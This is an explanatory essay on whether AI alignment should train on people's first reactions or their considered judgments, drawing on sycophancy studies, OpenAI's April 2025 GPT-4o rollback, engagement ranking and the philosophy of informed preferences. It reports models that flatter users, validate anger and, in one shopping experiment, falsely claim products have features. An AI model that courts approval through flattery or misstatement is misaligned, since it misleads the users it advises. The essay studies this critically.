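# Considered Judgments or First Reactions: Whose Preferences, and Which, Should AI Alignment Count?

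## What is being added up when an AI is trained on people's preferences?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, much of that work consists of asking people which answers they prefer, combining their replies, and training the model towards the result. Combining the replies is hard, and a person's first reply can also differ from the one they would give after finding out more, talking it over or sleeping on it.

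Suppose a woman shows a chatbot an angry message she has written to her brother and asks whether it is fair. The chatbot warmly tells her that the message is honest and brave, and that her brother needs to hear it. She gives the reply a thumbs-up and sends the message. A week later, her brother has stopped answering the phone. She rereads the exchange and decides that the reply was bad because it flattered her when she needed someone to slow her down. Which of her two judgments of the reply should the developer use?

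Studies have found parallels to both halves of the story. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic replies, ones that flatter or agree with the user, about 9% higher in quality than other replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They found a small number of users who sent partners or relatives a message Claude had drafted and came back regretting it, some of them writing "It wasn't me."

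Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, came closer to recording both a first reaction and a later judgment from the same person. Eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot's answers immediately, and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. They gave both ratings for 71 conversations. Their trust score changed in 40 of these, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed whatever she wrote. Another raised his accuracy score after reading several papers on his topic. The study had only eight participants, who mostly wanted help with homework, so it cannot establish how common such changes are.

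Each of the woman's verdicts has something in its favour. Her thumbs-up concerns only the reply, takes almost no effort to collect, and nobody talked her into it. Her later verdict draws on more information, since she has seen what the message did, but it also depends on luck, because if her brother had laughed and apologised, she might have gone on thinking well of the same flattery.

### Two routes into the model

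Preferences reach a model by two main routes, which developers often combine. The older one uses comparisons between answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the standard version, in which the model produces two answers to the same request and an annotator, a person whom the developer pays or asks to judge outputs, picks the better one. The developer uses many such picks to fit a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer for how much people would like it, including answers no annotator saw. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It can also use ratings from ordinary users, like the woman's thumbs-up.

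Somewhere in the middle of this, many people's picks turn into one score. Where annotators agree, the score simply estimates something they share. Where they disagree about values, fitting a reward model becomes a way of settling the disagreement, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a vote. (Under idealised conditions, Halpern and colleagues show, it ranks answers exactly as an old voting rule called the Borda count would.)

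In the other route, people write down principles for how the model should behave, and developers turn them into training examples. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company has Claude use the document to generate conversations where the principles might matter, responses that fit them, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can serve as training data for later versions. McMullan and Frazier (2026) report in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that mostly company employees write these documents, with some outside consultation and no democratic process. Exceptions include Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic experiment that drew its principles from members of the public.

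When an AI is trained on a written document, somebody still has to combine the principles that different people favour and decide what happens when two of them conflict, but the judgments being combined are of a different kind. An annotator working through a queue gives a quick answer about one pair of texts, while the people writing a constitution produce drafts, send them to reviewers and revise. Comparisons therefore tend to gather first reactions from many people, and constitutions the considered views of a few. This pairing isn't necessary, since a developer could give annotators an hour and a briefing, or throw together a list of principles from a one-minute poll.

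Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says the model should distinguish a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, and not confuse helpfulness with pleasing the user. On any natural reading, the woman's later verdict takes precedence. But the document's writers made that choice without asking her.

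### Reactions, judgments and stable answers

A momentary reaction, such as the thumbs-up, is the answer or rating a person gives at once, without added information, time or discussion. A considered judgment is the view a person holds after getting information, hearing arguments and having time to think. The woman's verdict a week later may be a considered judgment, but the delay alone does not make it one.

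Information, time and argument can all inform a considered judgment, but a person can gain one without the others. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants had to shop for a product with a particular feature, and consulted a chatbot whose training had rewarded it for immediate satisfaction. They rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average. The researchers then told those who had bought something whether it had the feature they needed, and the average fell to 2.65. This all happened in a single session, so the participants had gained one decisive fact but almost no time or argument. Time can also pass without anything prompting people to reconsider. Among the Claude users whom Sharma and colleagues studied, most of those who had adopted a false belief with the chatbot's encouragement, and had acted on it, went on believing it.

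Reflective endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of their own preferences or of an outcome. The woman's considered judgment is that the reply was poor, while reflective endorsement concerns whether she approves of her own wish for praise. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered in roughly this way, with passing wants at the bottom, then practical goals, then commitments about what sort of person to be, then abstract values, and notes that the layers can conflict. A person may also approve of a passing want on reflection. Someone who asks for comfort on the evening of a funeral, and gets it instead of a blunter answer, may look back a month later and be glad of it.

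Stability is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who says one day that a district should share medical resources equally between hospitals, and the next day, when nothing relevant has changed, that it should treat as many patients as possible. Someone who asked the doctor only once would record a clear preference and could not know that it would change. To measure stability, researchers repeat a question and calculate the share of times a person gives their more frequent answer. With two options, the score cannot fall below one half.

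An unstable answer may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply two ideas from survey research to RLHF. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question but replies anyway, as when an annotator scores a routine greeting for its values. A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. It carries some information about what the person cares about, but a different wording might have brought out something else. They object that the field has worked hard on how to combine annotations but has not systematically asked whether those annotations reflect preferences.

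It is tempting to use stability as the test and treat a steady answer as a thoughtful one. The two properties are distinct, and all four combinations occur:

| | Little reflection | Much reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Habit or party loyalty: a voter backs whatever the party backs, every time | A settled conviction: someone has heard the arguments and keeps reaching the same view |
| **Unstable** | A non-attitude: someone clicks through questions on which they have no opinion | A hard case: someone sees the force of several sides and comes down differently on different days |

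There is some evidence for the case in the right-hand cell of the bottom row. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 people over several sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs. Participants were less consistent if their choices drew on more of the patients' characteristics, and modestly less consistent if they took longer to answer. The most consistent participants began with comparatively simple patterns of choice and simplified them further over the sessions. Their views may have been settling, or they may equally have been getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues say that the choices alone cannot show which. A long response time also doesn't necessarily indicate reflection, since a distracted person is slow too. Still, a developer who kept only the most consistent answers from this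 group would risk discarding some of the people who took the most into account.

### One person's judgments, or different people's

Weighting by reflection can mean two different things. Within-person weighting replaces a person's first reaction with their considered judgment, or gives the judgment more weight. For example, the developer replaces the woman's thumbs-up with her later verdict and does the same for everybody else, so each person still contributes one rating. Between-person weighting gives some people's answers more influence than other people's. For example, the developer decides that the woman is a careful judge and her neighbour a careless one, and counts her ratings double.

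The difference matters because it changes who has grounds to object. If the developer picks the wrong one of the woman's two verdicts, she can object that the company is overruling her, and that charge of paternalism may well be fair, but she still counts as much as anyone else. Under the other scheme, her neighbour can object that her values shaped the model more than his did, and he may reject the justification that she thinks harder. Few people would mind giving better judges extra weight on a factual question, such as whether a piece of code runs, but questions of value have no agreed answer to check the judges against. If the time and training for reflection also vary with income, schooling or language, then weighting people by how much they reflect partly means weighting them by those things too.

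Between-person weighting is often done as quality control and seldom called weighting. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of ratings of how harmful various prompts were, which amounts to giving those people a weight of zero. Removing them flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. There are good reasons to remove people when their answers are non-attitudes, the case these researchers mainly have in mind. But inconsistency alone cannot identify non-attitudes because, as the table above shows, an annotator torn over a hard case gives much the same pattern of answers as one who is not paying attention.

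Giving more weight to people's considered judgments can also accidentally give some people more weight than others, because considered judgments take time and not everyone returns for later sessions. Of the 1,410 participants in the kidney study, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. A project might start with 60 people from one group and 40 from another, then invite them all back for a briefing and a discussion. If everyone in the larger group returns but only half of the smaller group does, counting only considered judgments reduces the smaller group's share from 40% to 25%. The developer could correct the shares afterwards, but the 20 who returned would then be speaking for the 20 who did not.

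How much of this should trouble a developer depends on three questions. The first is whether considered judgments are a better guide than first reactions to what people want or to what is right. If they are not, thumbs-up ratings will do, and they are far cheaper to collect. If they are, the second question is whether groups of people differ in how far their first answers lie from the judgments they would reach with more information and time. If the gap is much the same for every group, a developer could move from reactions to judgments without favouring any group's first answers over another's. If the gap differs, the third question is whether to give more influence to the people whose answers already look considered, or more time and information to the people whose answers do not.

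## What goes wrong when immediate reactions are the target?

A rating at the end of a conversation is partly a forecast. The person hasn't acted on the chatbot's advice yet, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and much of what they know about that comes from the chatbot. Liang and colleagues base their account of the problem on this point. If a developer rewards a model for high ratings, the model can get them either by giving advice that turns out well or by leaving people with the impression that it will, and the two look the same at the time of the rating.

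The ratings may work well enough at first, since a clear and relevant answer is both more pleasant and more useful than a muddled one. But training strengthens whatever raises the score, and confidence, praise and silence about drawbacks can raise it whether or not the advice is good. The more the developer trains on the score, the more of these features the model picks up, and the less reliably the score indicates whether people are better off. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

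Liang and colleagues trained a small language model as a shopping assistant, with a larger model playing the customers who rated it. They separately scored each customer's outcome: −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their outcome score fell below zero. In one exchange, the customer needed 8K resolution, and the trained model claimed that two of the products had it when none did.

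Their experiment with human shoppers, whose ratings fell once they learned what they had bought, also included a second chatbot, which the researchers had trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. People's immediate ratings of the two were almost identical, with the first ahead by 0.05 points out of 5. Yet 64% of the people who bought something using the first chatbot regretted their purchase, compared with 23% for the second. A developer who compared the two on immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the worse one. The researchers could tell which was worse because they had told each participant what to shop for, but this kind of check is rarely possible in real conversations.

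### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory of its users, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made these changes together, the episode cannot show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

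Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good but did not track sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded and was poorly suited to revealing that the signal had made the model sycophantic. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

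On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It had been monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so quick reactions may also have helped to expose the problem, at least once the flattery was this blatant. In its first account that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure that. It later added that it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow behaviour problems to block a launch even when user trials went well.

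### How much flattery do people want, and what does it do to them?

Several research teams have since measured how sycophantic models affect people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the participants who rated flattering replies more highly also came away with a more favourable view of their own conduct. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who got a version that did not simply side with them, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger, 62% and 28%, among 804 people who only read about a hypothetical conflict. People reported these intentions straight afterwards, and some may have apologised anyway.

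In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After their sessions, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and found the conversation more helpful than people with the neutral one did. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed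 to understand them.

Records of real use show a similar split between approval and later regret. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated. Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, approval stayed above average, presumably because they had not noticed anything wrong. Users can report a harm through a rating only if they know about it when they rate. The comparison is rough, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

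More flattery does not always make people more satisfied. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model: the standard version, one instructed to put accuracy first, a mild flatterer and a strong one. On a separate test in which a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version kept giving the correct answer 82% of the time, the standard version 60% and the strong flatterer 9%. Yet participants rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at an average of 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the standard one. The two flatterers scored no higher than the standard version, which was already fairly sycophantic. The accurate version's tone may also have lowered its ratings, since the instructions changed both tone and agreement. In a second experiment, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback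 on emails, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

The strongest evidence against the alarm about sycophancy comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest a sum or whether to share money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would move apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect but did not reverse it, and people found the more sycophantic version less useful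 and less enjoyable.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different comparisons. The study of personal conflicts compared a flattering adviser with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering adviser with no adviser. A flattering adviser can easily be worse than a franker one but better than none. Conlon and Schwardmann's result does count against the idea that training on ratings must produce ever more flattery. Flattery could instead stop increasing at the level people like best. That level may still be too high, but the evidence for this concerns personal and emotional matters, where the measured harms are mostly modest and short-term.

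### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have been optimising for immediate reactions for longer than chatbot developers have. In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet in them.

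The ranking favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see the tweets, users rated the ranked selection only slightly above the most recent tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and below them for political tweets (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform when the ranking was on.

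In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model how this can happen even on a platform that only wants its users to be happy. They treat each user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and would like to see a limited number of items. The impulsive self responds to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call this quality of content "moreishness", the same quality that makes people keep eating crisps.

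Let *v* be the average value of an item to the reflective self, *W* the value of whatever else the user could be doing, *q* the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more, and *p* the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. The expected benefit of a visit is therefore

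(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, so that the user wants ten items and gains half a point from each. The third column of the table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else. In the last column, moreish content is also better, with *v* rising by 0.4 × *p*.

| Chance that an item hooks the user (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Benefit, if value stays at 1.5 | Benefit, if value rises too |
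|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only the second column, so going from 10 items to 11 looks like the same small success in both cases, even though the user is worse off in one and better off in the other. If value stays fixed, visits are longest at 15 items, where the benefit reaches zero, and any further increase makes the user leave altogether. A company tracking engagement would see it rise and then collapse without warning.

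In this model, Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. With real people, that is open to dispute. People surveyed about what they want may describe the person they would like to be, or give the answer that sounds respectable. A man who says he wants fewer angry political tweets but reads them every evening may be failing to live up to his own wishes, or he may enjoy a political fight and be embarrassed to say so. He says and does the same things in either case, so we cannot tell from the mismatch whether his statement or his behavior is the mistake.

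Stated preferences also have biases. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user had asked for, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Each user's pool held only about twenty tweets, so a larger one might have given a different result. These answers also weren't considered judgments in any strong sense, since people gave them one tweet at a time in a survey, with no discussion or added information. Sharma and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting rather than a passing wish to defer to the chatbot.

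When a later fact settles the matter, as it did with the shoppers, it is reasonable to say that the first rating was wrong. But no later fact settles a question such as how much of an evening someone should spend on political anger, so preferring the reflective answer there requires a philosophical argument.

### What developers do with ratings now

Developers still use ratings along with other criteria. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that when it designs reward signals, it considers whether users like an answer, as well as whether the answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec. It also said that its trials before a release include thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role alongside written principles, and that most of this feedback captures short-term preferences.

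They also tested whether a reward model passes on the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a reward model from training meant to make a chatbot helpful, honest and harmless. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers the reward model scored highest. These encouraged users to hand over their judgment about as often as answers chosen at random. Unlike users, who seemed to prefer such answers, the reward model did not favour them, but it did little to discourage them.

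## Why should a considered judgment count for more than a first reaction?

A considered judgment often counts for more because the first reaction rested on a factual mistake. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron believes B is better and asks for it. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference, which Harsanyi defines as the one he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, is for A. A doctor who persuades Ron to take A changes which medicine he asks for in order to serve his goal of getting well.

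This argument has only two premises: Ron wants B as a means to something else, and he is wrong about what B does. It does not depend on reflection being wiser than impulse. It applies to the shoppers who regretted their purchases once they learned what they had bought, and also to people who never find out. As Harsanyi points out, we want real success, love and respect, and would not accept an illusion of them even if it felt exactly the same. The woman with the angry message presumably wanted it to be fair, not just to feel that it was. If so, the chatbot failed her even if her brother never replied and she never reconsidered.

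Where no fact settles the matter, though, the argument needs more premises.

### By whose standard is the first reaction wrong?

In an earlier essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi defends a principle of preference autonomy, under which the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be that person's own wants. This seems to forbid correcting anyone's preferences, so he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning possible, and a state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Since the corrected preferences still belong to the person, Harsanyi thinks that following them respects autonomy.

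The condition about information is the easiest to accept. The one about state of mind is harder, because somebody has to decide which states are conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi's test case is drug addiction. An addict may know every relevant fact and still be torn, and Harsanyi would accept whatever the addict decides after careful thought, including a decision to keep using. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he cared more about thinking clearly than about avoiding pain. Harsanyi would also accept the decision of a patient who weighed the same facts and chose the painkillers.

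In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a reason why the addict's decision should outrank the craving, even though both belong to the same person. He distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. He sides with the second desire, so taking the drug is a defeat for him. On this view, the later judgment has authority because it expresses which desire the person wants to act on.

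The standard objection is that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If it needs no backing from a higher-order desire, it is unclear why a first-order desire does. If it does need backing, so will the third-order desire that backs it, and so on. Frankfurt replied that the regress stops when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly and has no further doubts. That seems to describe someone whose mind is made up accurately, but people can be wholehearted about a prejudice. They can also be ashamed of harmless desires because they were brought up to be.

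John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defines considered judgments as those we make in conditions where our moral sense is likely to work well. We set aside judgments we made hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when we stood to gain from the answer. Then we look for principles that would explain the remaining judgments, and where the two conflict, we revise whichever seems less secure. When no conflicts remain, we have reached what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. He trusts considered judgments because of the conditions in which we make them, so a quick judgment can qualify. Most people condemn slavery instantly, for example, and this counts as a considered judgment. His view therefore supports discarding a rating someone gave in a rage, but not preferring a judgment merely because it took longer.

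None of these arguments implies that reflective people should count for more than others. Harsanyi's mathematics makes this especially clear. He shows that if everyone's preferences are rational, and the moral judge's preferences are too, and the judge favours whatever at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, then the judge must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ, with every weight *a* above zero.

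A further axiom, that individuals should get equal treatment, makes the weights equal. Harsanyi's case for true preferences concerns only what goes into each *U*. Giving some of a person's preferences more weight changes that person's *U*, while giving some people more weight than others changes the *a*s, so an argument for one is not yet an argument for the other.

Harsanyi also excludes sadistic, envious and malicious preferences because of their content, even if they would survive full information. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), defended this kind of filtering partly because people often don't want all of their own preferences to count. A developer may have good reason to keep cruelty out of a model's training because cruelty is wrong, but it would be a mistake to assume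 that cruel annotators just haven't thought hard enough.

### How much would a person have to know?

Harsanyi's true preferences belong to a family of theories that philosophers call full-information accounts. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), refined the idea by asking what a fully informed self would want the uninformed self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. What the informed self wants for the uninformed self may differ from what it wants for itself. An all-knowing person, for example, doesn't need a library but would want their ignorant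 counterpart to visit one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes converge and hold back where they don't. Under this proposal, a developer would need to predict a judgment that no one has made, and the people concerned could not easily check the prediction.

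In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two arguments that Connie Rosati made against full-information accounts that year. One questions whether advice from a fully informed version of me has authority over me. This adviser needs empathy to know what it is like for my friends when I point out their faults. If I have none, the adviser will care about things that I don't. I then have no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order a chocolate pie because a chocolate-loving version of them would want it.

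Her other argument is that the adviser could not exist. Someone choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness would need an adviser who could fully appreciate both. But fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled character on which to base a preference.

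David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that an adviser who remembers other lives may be unable to fully know what it is like to live in a closed religious community, because part of that experience may be never having known anything else. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), noted that the same fact can arouse different desires when presented as a statistic, a picture or a story. "Vivid exposure to the facts" therefore does not determine a single reaction.

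Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. If someone without much empathy wishes to be kinder, an empathetic adviser appeals to something they care about. Norlin objects that Rosati finds the ideal adviser hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. He also suggests that a weaker standard could be enough, namely what the person would want if she knew everything *she* is capable of knowing. Rosati herself allows for ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

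This more modest standard is the one that matters for AI developers, who can give people a briefing and an afternoon to think, but not full information. However, if full information defines the right answer, partial information may not bring people closer to it. A patient who learns about a drug's side effects but not its benefits may end up further from her informed preference than when she knew neither. So a considered judgment deserves extra weight only if the added information was reasonably balanced. Even then, no one knows how far it is from a full-consideration attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and thought.

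### Is there a true preference to find?

In all these theories, better conditions are supposed to reveal, or at least determine, what the person prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always a preference to reveal. They describe an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, but we cannot infer from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

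Many economists treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They argue that psychology gives no support for such an agent. Psychologists do distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, but the slow kind may have evolved to assist the fast kind, so we can't assume that it can produce a complete set of preferences on its own.

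In their thought experiment, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either the cream cake or the fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, yet he still feels drawn to whichever item is at the front. If nothing he knows determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking that item. If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would be odd to say that this invention had been Joe's true preference all along.

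Reflection can still expose real conflicts, as a story about the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates. He considered two choices between gambles, whose prizes can be laid out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gamble 1** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 2** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Gamble 3** | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
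| **Gamble 4** | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, as many people do. Then he noticed from a table like this one that the last column makes no difference within either pair. Without that column, the two choices are identical. He decided that his answer to the second choice had been a mistake and switched to Gamble 3. His judgment had improved by his own standards, since he accepted the principle that his first answers violated. But the table shows only that the answers conflict with the principle. Switching to Gamble 2 instead would have restored consistency just as well. One could also reject the principle, as did Maurice Allais, who devised the problem.

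Defenders of purification reply that they don't need to assume an inner agent. Suppose someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each one. It seems fair to say that she would prefer to stop, because stopping fits the rest of her attitudes. This seems right, and Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. But the reply doesn't help with Joe if nothing else in his attitudes favours either food. For cases like his, Bernheim and Rangel, two economists whom Infante and colleagues discuss, propose respecting only the preferences that stay the same however the options are presented, and accepting the ambiguity that remains.

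If people sometimes have no preference before they deliberate, then deliberating is partly how they form one. A developer who uses their conclusions can't always claim to have discovered what they already wanted. The stronger defence is that deliberation gave people a better basis for their preference than the order of items on a counter.

### When thinking makes the choice worse

Even a modest case for reflection assumes that thinking usually helps, but some well-known experiments suggest that it can do harm. Wilson and Schooler, in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very poor. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the rest filled in an unrelated questionnaire. On average, the ratings of students who had not listed reasons correlated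 with the tasters' rankings at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

Students may have no reason to agree with experts about jam, but a later experiment avoids this objection by measuring people's own satisfaction. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson and colleagues let students pick a poster to take home. Of those who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking the posters, 36% chose a humorous one over a fine-art print, compared with 5% of the others. About three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their posters than the others were.

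Wilson's explanation is that people don't fully know why they like things. When asked, they come up with reasons that are easy to put into words, then shift their preference to match. For example, it is easier to say what is funny about a poster of a cat than what is good about a Monet. McMackin and Slovic, in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), found that giving reasons also worsened people's judgments of advertisements but improved their answers to factual questions, so the harm seems to depend on the task. Wilson's participants also received no new information and heard no one else's arguments, so the results are stronger evidence against explaining one's preferences alone than against a briefing or a discussion. They are still relevant to AI training, since a developer who wants more thoughtful ratings might well start by asking annotators to justify them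 in writing.

First reactions can also carry information that a person cannot yet express, as when OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o. The same can be true of moral reactions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn thinks it over and concludes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't do it and blames his own weakness. His sympathy was a response to a wrong that the moral principles he had learned left out, and more reflection on those principles would have made him behave worse.

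This is not a reason to trust gut feelings in general. They are most reliable when people have had long practice and prompt feedback, as experienced nurses and firefighters have. A user who likes being flattered gets feedback only from the flattery. It seems sensible to do what Rawls's method already suggests and treat a strong first reaction as something a person has to explain when forming a considered judgment. If someone feels uneasy about an answer but approves of it after discussion, it matters whether the discussion addressed the reason for her unease or she was just talked out of it.

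### Approval that an AI has helped to produce

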